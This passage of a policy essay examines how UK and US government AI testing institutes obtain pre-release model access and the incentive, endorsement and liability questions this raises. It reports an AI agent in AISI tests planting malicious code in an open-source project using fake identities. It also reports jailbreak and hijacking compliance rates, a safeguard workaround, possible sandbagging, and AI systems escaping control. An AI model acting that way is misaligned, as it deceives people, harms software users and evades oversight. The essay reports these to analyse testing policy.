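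Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary route instead. A company would give CAISI a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to happen imminently. If so, the director could draw on an existing fund to help local governments, businesses and others find and repair weaknesses. The company would remain free to release the model.

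This plan would give test results practical consequences without making CAISI an arbiter. Its weakest point is the trigger for the fund. Ball and Frazier argue convincingly that releasing a powerful hacking model could cause significant harm, but they say less about why the harm would be specific or imminent. A new model might make thousands of attacks slightly more likely without anyone being able to predict which hospital would be attacked or when. CISA's director could receive an alarming report from CAISI and still be unsure whether the law allowed the agency to spend the money.

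The plan also depends on companies agreeing to take part. Ball and Frazier think they would, because no company wants to explain after a wave of attacks why it skipped the federal test, and because cooperation might prevent a mandatory system. These are good reasons for an American company to cooperate with CAISI, but weaker reasons to cooperate with AISI, because the US government can do such a company more damage than any other government can.

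### How AISI lost early access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before its release. According to Kelly's account of that report, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. People familiar with the matter said the decision caused concern within the British government and AISI.

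Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not address the missing test. Later in the month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute did not have access to the model.

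AISI still had access to some American models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model in the week of its release. AISI could also presumably use Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. But Fable's safeguards block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which are among the tasks AISI most needs to test.

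The restriction to American organisations doesn't fully explain why Anthropic left AISI out. Ticong notes that the previous model, Mythos 5, was also limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, and AISI still tested it. In those tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

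AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not represent normal use. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. That pause could have influenced the decision about Mythos 5.1, but no reported statement by Anthropic or AISI establishes a connection.

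On September 24, Politico offered a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

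A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. The request is therefore well supported, by one anonymous official on each side, though neither company publicly confirmed receiving it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. That fits the company's reference to working with the US government, but it does not prove that AISI missed Mythos 5.1 because of the request.

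The official described an order of testing, not a permanent ban. If that is right, AISI's work on Astra did not necessarily break the policy, because American agencies may have finished testing the model first. But if a company plans to launch as soon as the American tests end, a British institute that has to wait for them gets the model when the public does, too late for its findings to change what the company releases.

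None of these reports identifies a law that required the companies to comply with the White House's request, but Anthropic might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse. In June, the Commerce Department's restrictions had led the company to switch off two of its models. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

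On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report, and The Straits Times' version, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access "was restored" after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI was without access for longer, because it had already missed Mythos 5.1 at the start of September.

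Later evidence suggests that AISI is testing Anthropic's models again. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published two days later, lists a section on UK AISI testing in the model's system card. Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each release, so AISI probably had the model before launch. The section heading alone doesn't show which version AISI had, or for how long.

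AISI has therefore very probably regained early access, but it has no stronger right to it than it had in August. AISI lost that access without ever declaring a model too dangerous, which complicates the argument that companies would shut out a tester that gave verdicts.

### Models that anyone can test

A tester does not need the developer's permission to examine a model whose weights are public. Anyone with enough computing power can download such an open-weight model and run it for as long as they like. They can also train it further to remove its refusals, which gives them something close to a helpful-only version.

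CAISI used this freedom to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, and concluded that they underperformed in areas including accuracy, security and cost efficiency. In 2024, the British and American institutes planned their first joint exercise, with at least one test on a publicly accessible model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*. Publicly accessible models can also include ones that people can use through a website but cannot download.

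Testing a downloaded model has limits. The developer may not explain how it trained the model or what its own tests found. Unless the developer shares the model in advance, the testers get it at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse it. They can warn the people who defend computer networks, but the developer cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded.

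The US government's plans in the summer of 2026 did not close this gap. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) relays an Axios report that a planned security review would apply only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. That focus makes sense for access, because testers most need permission for closed models. But the review would leave out open-weight models, for which a warning before release matters most because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

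## Whether judging models would cost the institutes their access

AISI and CAISI get access to most unreleased models only because companies let them. Companies have a reason to do so when they expect useful advice, but a company that expects the tester to declare its product too dangerous has a reason to refuse, or to hand the model over late and with little help. If companies acted on this, an institute that became an arbiter might get access to few unreleased models.

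The clearest official statement of this argument comes from aviation. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own near-accidents. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish pilots would discourage them from reporting, so it asked NASA to run the scheme instead. Charles Billings, one of the scheme's founders at NASA, thought the people who run the aviation system should decide what to do about the reports, because those decisions involve costs and benefits. The reporting scheme had to stay "objective and dispassionate" to be credible.

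Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI can no longer be certain of the leading developers' goodwill, but they don't say that AISI would lose it by giving verdicts on models.

### What a company weighs

Suppose a company is deciding whether to share a model with an arbiter. Let B be the benefit of testing, R the cost of refusing, p the chance of an adverse verdict and C the cost of that verdict. The company shares the model when:

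B + R > p × C

Suppose the company gains 10 by sharing its model, loses nothing by refusing and loses 200 if the verdict is adverse. If it thinks the chance of an adverse verdict is 2%, its expected loss is 4, so it shares the model. If it thinks the chance is 10%, its expected loss is 20, so it refuses, though it would share if refusing meant losing more than 10. When refusing loses it nothing, the break-even point is a 5% chance.

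So the companies that refuse are the ones with the most to fear from a test. An arbiter that depended on permission would mostly see models it was going to clear, while an advisor would see more of the dangerous ones. If the company lost 50 instead of 200 from a worrying report without a verdict, it would share its model whenever the chance of such a report was below 20%.

Refusing may also hurt the company, even without a law. Customers and officials may suspect that it expected a bad result, and a government may learn about the danger in another way. Suppose the company has a 6% chance of losing the same 200 even if it keeps the tester out. Sharing a model with a 10% chance of an adverse verdict then adds only four percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 8, so the company shares after all.

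Governments could raise that 6% by improving their other sources of information. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes using public evidence, such as conversations that users post online and records of internet connections, to look for AI systems that have escaped human control. This doesn't require the developers' cooperation, but it mostly detects trouble after a model is in use, so it can't replace a test before release.

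### What a legal duty to share would change

A law could penalise companies for refusing access. If the penalty for withholding a model were 100, the company in the example would share it whenever the chance of an adverse verdict was below 55%. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, suggests making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. But a company can leave Britain if complying would cost more than its British business is worth. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends aligning the rules with those of the US and the EU, which would make leaving much less attractive.

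It is harder to compel a company to be helpful. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". A law can require a company to supply a version of its model without safeguards and answer a list of questions, but it can't easily make an engineer mention an unusual prompt that makes the model much better at hacking.

Suppose a company that gives testers only the minimum help reduces its chance of an adverse finding from 10% to 4%, because the testers miss things, and reduces the benefit of testing from 10 to 4. The table shows the company's expected gain or loss from each choice, assuming that an adverse finding means a loss of 200 if the tester is an arbiter and 50 if the tester is an advisor.

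| Company's choice | Arbiter, refusal costs nothing | Arbiter, refusal costs 100 | Advisor, refusal costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | −10 | −10 | +5 |
| Minimum help | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| Refusal | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The company refuses to help an arbiter without legal power, gives minimum help to one with it, and gives full help to an advisor. Legal power lets the arbiter test a model it would not otherwise have seen, but with so little help, it is more likely to miss a danger.

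Changing the burden of proof would help with part of this problem. If a company could not release a model until testers had cleared it, the company would want to give them enough time and information to reach a conclusion. But it would still have little reason to point out a prompt that might make its model fail.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning the pilots of other airlines.

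The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980) explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that these organisations remembered an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out information they gave it. The FAA then brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, as an "honest broker", and agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. The new system opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

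A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the person for more detail. They then remove identifying information, return the part of the form with the person's name, and destroy the original report. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it, because NASA can't do so itself.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. It also waives the fine or licence suspension if it learns of the violation from another source, though it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have reported the incident within ten days, not broken the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. Neither protection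 covers crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities along with the reporter's name.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The tenfold rise in 1976 is good evidence that pilots cared about who received their reports, but pilots' and controllers' organisations also began to encourage their members to take part around the time NASA arrived. A clearer comparison comes from a near-miss reporting scheme that the FAA ran from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, reports fell dramatically, and it eventually abandoned the scheme. The FAA was in charge throughout, so the fall suggests that fear of punishment matters even when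 the same organisation receives the reports.

In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that immunity had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

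Bond wanted to end the immunity but settled for narrowing it. From then on, a report protected only the person who filed it, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. The number of reports per year still rose in the long run, from just over 5,000 in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023, although online forms and reports forwarded by airlines account for some of the growth. Pilots kept reporting to NASA even though the FAA, a separate agency, could still find them at fault, as long as it could not use their reports against them.

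This is the strongest historical support for keeping an AI tester away from enforcement, but AI companies differ from pilots in two important ways. A pilot can stay silent about a mistake without anyone noticing, but when Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, newspapers reported it within about a week. NASA can also remove a pilot's name and still publish a useful warning, whereas an AI test result is much less useful without the model's name, as AISI's anonymous results of May 2024 showed.

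NASA describes voluntary aviation safety reports as a complement to mandatory reporting and accident investigation, and warns that they are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. The models that companies choose to submit for testing may also be unrepresentative.

### What CAISI publishes about Chinese and American models

CAISI doesn't need permission to test Chinese models whose weights are public. If fear of losing access makes a tester more discreet, we should expect CAISI to be blunter about Chinese companies than about its American partners.

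NIST's CAISI published a blunt assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from their users' tasks, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

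CAISI's later assessments were more favourable to the Chinese developers. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found that GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, was similar in cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The AI Security Institute found the same similarity on its narrower cyber tasks, which is some evidence that CAISI was not simply playing down Chinese models. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

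CAISI publishes much less about what it finds in American models. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's announcements included assessments of particular DeepSeek and Z.ai models, while American developers appeared mainly as partners in joint work. One exception was a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, from before CAISI had that name. The assessments of Chinese models used American models as the standard of comparison. The 8% compliance rate, for example, might have worried readers on its own, but it looked reassuring next to DeepSeek's 94%.

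This difference fits the argument that testers stay quiet to keep their access, but there are other explanations. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI is also supposed to promote American AI. Some findings about American models may be classified. CAISI might publish in much the same way even if it had a legal right to test American models.

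AISI is a better test of the argument because it depends on companies' permission and belongs to a foreign government. It still reported that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever observed. OpenAI later gave it access to newer models, and Anthropic very probably did too. A tester can therefore publish alarming measurements without permanently losing access. But a company that sells powerful models may not mind a government institute confirming how powerful they are. It would probably object much more to a verdict that a model had crossed a danger line.

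### What happened after the June 2026 restrictions

If fear of the consequences were enough to stop companies from sharing, they should have become much less willing to share after US restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

Companies seem to have kept sharing their models. In September the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI did, which makes sense only if companies were still sharing them with those agencies. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same month.

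This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. The government had acted on a competitor's report, so Anthropic could not have protected itself by keeping CAISI out. The restrictions also showed companies how much damage the government could do to them, which gave them a new reason not to offend it. In the calculation above, companies now had more to lose from an adverse verdict, but they also had more to lose from refusing access and were more likely to be restricted without a test.

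Companies' continued sharing therefore suggests that they will accept considerable risk when a powerful government asks for a model. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept verdicts from AISI, which has no comparable power over them. It also does not show whether their engineers became less forthcoming.

### Whether access is worth keeping at the price of silence

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute questioned whether AISI gained reliable access to models by not judging them. Companies were reportedly withholding models even though AISI gave no verdicts. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing is "meaningless" without the power to keep dangerous models off the market.

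Testing institutes can be useful without enforcement powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which companies could fix. NASA's reporting system also lacks enforcement powers, but it had issued 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. Eisenbraun describes a case near Las Vegas in which controllers had assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning.

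But the FAA had every reason to stop aircraft from flying into mountains. An AI company may be just as glad to learn about a weakness it can repair in a week, but it will be much less glad to learn that it should delay a product on which it has spent billions. Access that depends on an institute's silence is therefore useful for finding faults that companies want to fix, but least useful when a model is too dangerous to release.

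Another option is for AISI or CAISI to run the tests and a separate body to judge the results. This wouldn't automatically protect access. If the separate body can use the results to block a model, the company faces the same 10% chance of losing 200. Pilots trust NASA partly because the FAA can't use their reports against them. An AI regulator bound by the same rule would have to run its own tests.

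As a compromise, the testing institute could pass on only results above a line agreed in advance, much as NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents. Companies could then discuss lesser weaknesses freely. But a company that expected its model to cross the line would still have a reason to keep the testers out, so the government would need a legal right of access to the models that worried it most.

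## Implied endorsement and blame when a government tests a model

Companies get free expertise from a government test, and they can also mention the test when they launch the model. A customer who reads that government specialists examined a model before it went on sale may assume that the government was satisfied with it. AISI and CAISI do not approve models, but they publish only part of what they find, so the company's description of a test may be the only one the public sees.

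It would be reasonable to assume that government testers had accepted a released model if a bad result could stop its release. An airliner cannot legally fly in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, so seeing one in flight is good evidence that the authorities accepted it. An AI company can usually release a model whatever AISI or CAISI finds, so a release shows that the company was satisfied but reveals very little about what the testers thought.

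### AISI's disclaimers

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, addressed this misunderstanding three months after its launch. It said that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a model's safety and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It gave companies feedback but did not warrant that the feedback was accurate. It repeated that it was neither a regulator nor responsible for release decisions, and it described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

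AISI also said that it could not test every model, so it picked those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on factors such as the computing power used in training. A test was therefore closer to a sign of suspicion than of approval. Outsiders could not easily tell what a test had covered, because AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone from gaming them.

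People who read AISI's own statements seem to have understood that its tests do not certify systems as safe or unsafe. Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, told members of techUK, a British technology industry body, that the tests were not meant as "stamps" for safe or unsafe systems. Raconteur, a business publication, treated AISI's results as a warning to buyers. It reported that AISI had tested 22 anonymised models, that all were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that 1.8 million attempts had exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. It advised companies in regulated industries to run their own stress tests instead of relying on trusted suppliers.

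Many people will hear about a test from the company that made the model, or from a short news story, without any disclaimer. Ticong called AISI Britain's "AI safety watchdog", a word that readers may associate with regulators that can punish companies.

People can also blame a tester for not doing a job it has expressly declined. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised AISI for failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, three months after AISI had said it was not trying to designate any system as safe. The criticism makes sense as a complaint about the British system, in which no public body provides that assurance before a model's release.

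### How Anthropic described government tests of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) said the safeguards were robust enough for a general release. As evidence, the company said that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. Other outside testers had not found one either, although AISI had "made progress towards one" during brief testing.

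Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. But the result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted against the company's conclusion, and readers couldn't tell by how much. AISI might have got past one minor safeguard, or it might have needed only another day to get past them all. None of AISI's blog posts from May 21 to June 30 was about Fable 5. They covered subjects such as partnerships with Germany and Australia and a release of engineering tools.

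Three days after the launch, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model. When the government lifted them, Anthropic announced improved safeguards in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It did not mention AISI's progress, though it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

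This comes much closer to a government endorsement. The word "agree" presents Anthropic's opinion of its own product as one that CAISI shares. Anthropic did not say how CAISI tested the safeguards, how long the tests lasted or what standard "extraordinarily strong" referred to. It also left unclear whether CAISI tested the old safeguards before the June 9 launch or only after Amazon researchers reported a way around them.

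Anthropic's account may be accurate, but CAISI publishes little about American models, so readers have no fuller account to check it against. Someone deciding whether to trust Fable 5 needed the kind of detail AISI had published about its tests of Mythos Preview in April.

Claims can also grow stronger as other people repeat them. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop correctly attributed the account of CAISI's tests to Anthropic. But it reported that the new safeguards would block the techniques Amazon had found "99.9%" of the time, when the figure in Anthropic's post was "over 99%". A rate just over 99% could let through almost ten attempts in a thousand, rather than one.

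METR's right to approve the final summary of its work for Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. AISI and CAISI could similarly ask that companies, whenever they cite a test, be required to print a short statement from the institute of what it tested, for how long and what it left out. The institutes would not have to give a verdict. Some companies might stop mentioning the tests, but that would also remove the impression of government approval.

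### Blame for clearing, delaying and staying silent

An arbiter, by contrast, is likely to be blamed more for clearing a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. Drug regulators face the same imbalance. If criminals use a cleared model to shut down a hospital, people can see who was harmed and when, and an official's name is on the clearance. If the arbiter holds back a safe model for three months, the people who lose out may never know it, such as those at a company that would have used the model to find a hole in its software before thieves did.

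A simple calculation shows how this could affect decisions. Let q be the chance that releasing a model causes a disaster, H the harm from that disaster and D the loss from delaying the model. If delay would prevent the disaster, release is better when:

q × H < D

Suppose the harm from a disaster, H, is 1,000 and the harm from delaying a model, D, is 20. Release is then better whenever the chance of disaster is below 2%. But an official who expects to get all the blame for a disaster and only a tenth of the blame for a delay will treat D as 2 and clear a model only if the chance is below 0.2%. That official would hold back a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which does 20 in harm to avoid an expected harm of 10.

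Pressures other than blame may make an arbiter too lenient. It may have too few staff to look closely, or depend on the companies it judges. If the harm would come years later, its officials may expect to have left by then.

An advisor can be blamed for staying silent. If AISI told only the developer about a weakness and criminals later exploited it, people would ask why AISI had not warned the public. AISI could protect itself by publishing a warning about almost every model, since it would not suffer from any resulting delay, but readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. AISI also faces pressure to say less, because it wants to keep its access to models, and both pressures are unrelated to how dangerous a particular model is.

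Supporters of an arbiter can reply that a named decision-maker is easier to hold to account. When several bodies share the work, each can blame another. The company can say the government tested its model, and the institute can say the company decided to release it.

The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the reply. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said that the technique Amazon reported had exposed no such abilities, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. CAISI exists to examine technical disagreements like this one, yet the public heard of its opinion through one of the parties. If CAISI had published a signed verdict with reasons, outsiders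 could have checked the reasoning and legislators could have questioned whoever signed it.

The reply is persuasive if the arbiter has to publish its reasons. If it can say "cleared" or "not cleared" without explanation, people will know who made the decision but will struggle to hold it to account. The arbiter should also have to explain its delays and estimate the losses they cause, which would make excessive caution more visible. Even then, a hospital that had to close would get far more attention than an estimate in a report.

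### Suing the US government: *Varig* and *Berkovitz*

Courts have had to decide whether people harmed by an approved product can sue the body that approved it. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, except when the claim is based on a "discretionary function", meaning an official's use of judgment on a matter of policy.

The leading case, *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), combined lawsuits over two aircraft fires. One began in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and smoke killed most of the passengers. The airline and the victims' families argued that the government should not have certified the aircraft, because its waste bin did not meet a rule on containing fires. The other fire destroyed a small air taxi and killed everyone on board. A court traced it to a badly installed fuel line for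 a cabin heater, which the FAA had approved.

The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that neither group could sue the government. The manufacturer had the duty to make an aircraft that met the rules. The FAA had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it", and only checked samples of the manufacturer's work. With fewer than 400 engineers, it couldn't have done much more. One manufacturer estimated that certifying a new wide-body aircraft meant submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes. The record contained no evidence that an inspector had ever looked at the waste bin or the heater. The Court held that how much to check was a policy choice about limited resources, which judges should not second-guess.

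The air taxi's owner, Dowdle, had bought it partly because he took the FAA's certificate as a sign that the aircraft was airworthy. The certificate covered only a design change, the addition of the heater. A customer might make a similar mistake by reading a test of one AI safeguard as approval of the whole model.

Most of the Court's reasoning would protect CAISI. CAISI is small and, like the FAA, has to choose how to use limited resources, including which models to test, which dangers to look for and when to stop. It also issues no certificate, so someone harmed by a model would find it harder to show that CAISI's mistake had put the model on the market.

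Congress also made an exception for claims that arise from misrepresentation. The government tried to use it in *Varig*, but the appeals court decided that the complaint was about a careless inspection, not a false statement. The Supreme Court ruled for the government without relying on this exception. The exception could matter more for an advisor, because an advisor gives the public a statement of what it measured. Someone who relied on a mistaken CAISI report would find it hard to argue that their complaint was about anything other than that statement.

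Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court made clear that this protection has limits. At two months old, Kevan Berkovitz took an oral polio vaccine that gave him polio and left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and for releasing the batch that contained his dose. The government argued that nobody could sue over anything an agency did as a regulator.

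The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. It asked whether the officials had a choice and, if so, whether the choice involved policy judgment. If a law required a specific action and they didn't take it, the exception gave the government no protection. The table applies the Court's answers to an imaginary AI arbiter.

| Alleged mistake over the vaccine | Does the exception block the lawsuit? | Similar mistake by an AI arbiter |
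|---|---|---|
| Officials licensed it without test data that the law required | No | Clearing a model before receiving test results that the law requires |
| Officials licensed it without deciding whether it met the standards, or after deciding that it did not | No | Clearing a model without applying the capability line, or after finding that the model had crossed it |
| Officials wrongly decided that it met the standards | Only if the decision involved policy judgment | Wrongly deciding that the network a model broke into was not "reasonably hardened" |
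| Officials knowingly released a substandard batch, against their own policy of stopping every such batch | No, if the policy left them no choice | Knowingly clearing a model that scored above a limit fixed in advance |

The Court had to assume that the family's allegations were true, and it decided only that the lawsuit could continue. It did not find that officials had made any of these mistakes.

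Under *Berkovitz*, the government loses its protection from lawsuits if officials ignore test rules fixed in advance, because such rules leave less room for policy judgment. An arbiter that wanted to avoid lawsuits might therefore prefer a vague capability line, which outsiders would find harder to check.

*Berkovitz* poses little legal risk to CAISI while it remains an advisor, because its tests rest on voluntary agreements that give it a lot of freedom. CAISI's own test plan could add to that risk only if it left staff no choice. AISI would be subject to British law, and these American rulings do not bind British courts.

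### Suing a private certifier: TÜV Rheinland and PIP

European courts have been less protective of TÜV Rheinland, a German company that certifies products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. Under European law, PIP needed certification to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many of the implants with an unapproved silicone gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

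Women with the implants then sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French commercial court found the company liable in 2013, while German courts rejected similar claims. One German claimant, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 and argued that checking PIP's invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a certifier.

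The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier of medical implants had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But the certifier's job was to protect the people who would use the product, and if it had evidence that the product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left national law to determine when a certifier that failed to do so must pay damages.

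In France, the outcome depended on whether TÜV Rheinland had overlooked a warning. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first French appeal court to hold the company liable, though it had found no fault in an earlier case in 2015. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. PIP made about 20,000 implants in 2004 but bought none of the approved gel that year. It hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not falsify its records for the approved gel, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department.

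TÜV Rheinland argued that matching gel purchases to implants would have required reconstructing PIP's accounts, a complicated task it had no reason to attempt. The judges considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

But the Cour de cassation quashed the part of the ruling on compensation. The lower court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit at which it should have noticed the problem. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to carry out inspections that might have revealed the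 defect.

TÜV Rheinland still denies responsibility. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. Euronews (2021) reported that one of its lawyers suggested it had become a scapegoat because it was solvent. PIP had no money left, so this may explain why the claimants pursued TÜV Rheinland, but it doesn't rebut the evidence of the missing gel purchases.

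A similar claim against AISI would be hard to win. No statute gives AISI duties that it could breach, while European law set out what TÜV Rheinland had to do as a certifier. TÜV Rheinland's approval also allowed PIP to sell its implants, but companies can release models without AISI's approval. A law that made AISI an arbiter could give it such duties and require companies to get its approval before release.

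The French rulings are still a useful warning to testers, because having checked only the procedures was a weak defence once the auditors had evidence of a problem. An AI tester whose records show a model finding the answer key, or suspiciously failing easy tasks, should investigate even if the test plan does not require it. Testers also need to record what they knew and when, because the French case depended on a particular audit in November 2004.

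### Whether a company could use a test in its own defence

None of these rulings decided whether a manufacturer can use a government test as a defense. In *Varig*, the Supreme Court said the duty to meet safety rules stayed with the manufacturer and the operator even after the FAA had issued a certificate. PIP's managers were convicted of crimes despite TÜV Rheinland's certificates, but PIP had deceived its certifier, so its case is a poor guide to what would happen to an honest company.

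In a lawsuit, a test by AISI would help a company less than a certificate would. If the company argued that AISI had approved its model, the other side could quote AISI's disclaimers. The company might do better to argue that inviting government testers showed reasonable care.

The test could also help someone suing the company. Anthropic's launch announcement shows that the company knew AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If someone had completed that jailbreak and used it to cause harm, a claimant could have cited the announcement as evidence that Anthropic knew of the weakness when it released the model. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to publicise good results from government tests and keep quiet about bad ones.

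## The case for separating the tester from the decision-maker, and the case against

AISI and CAISI measure what models can do and leave decisions about release to others. One defence of this arrangement is that different people should handle science and policy. American regulators argued over that idea in the 1970s and early 1980s, in disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer.

### Risk assessment and risk management

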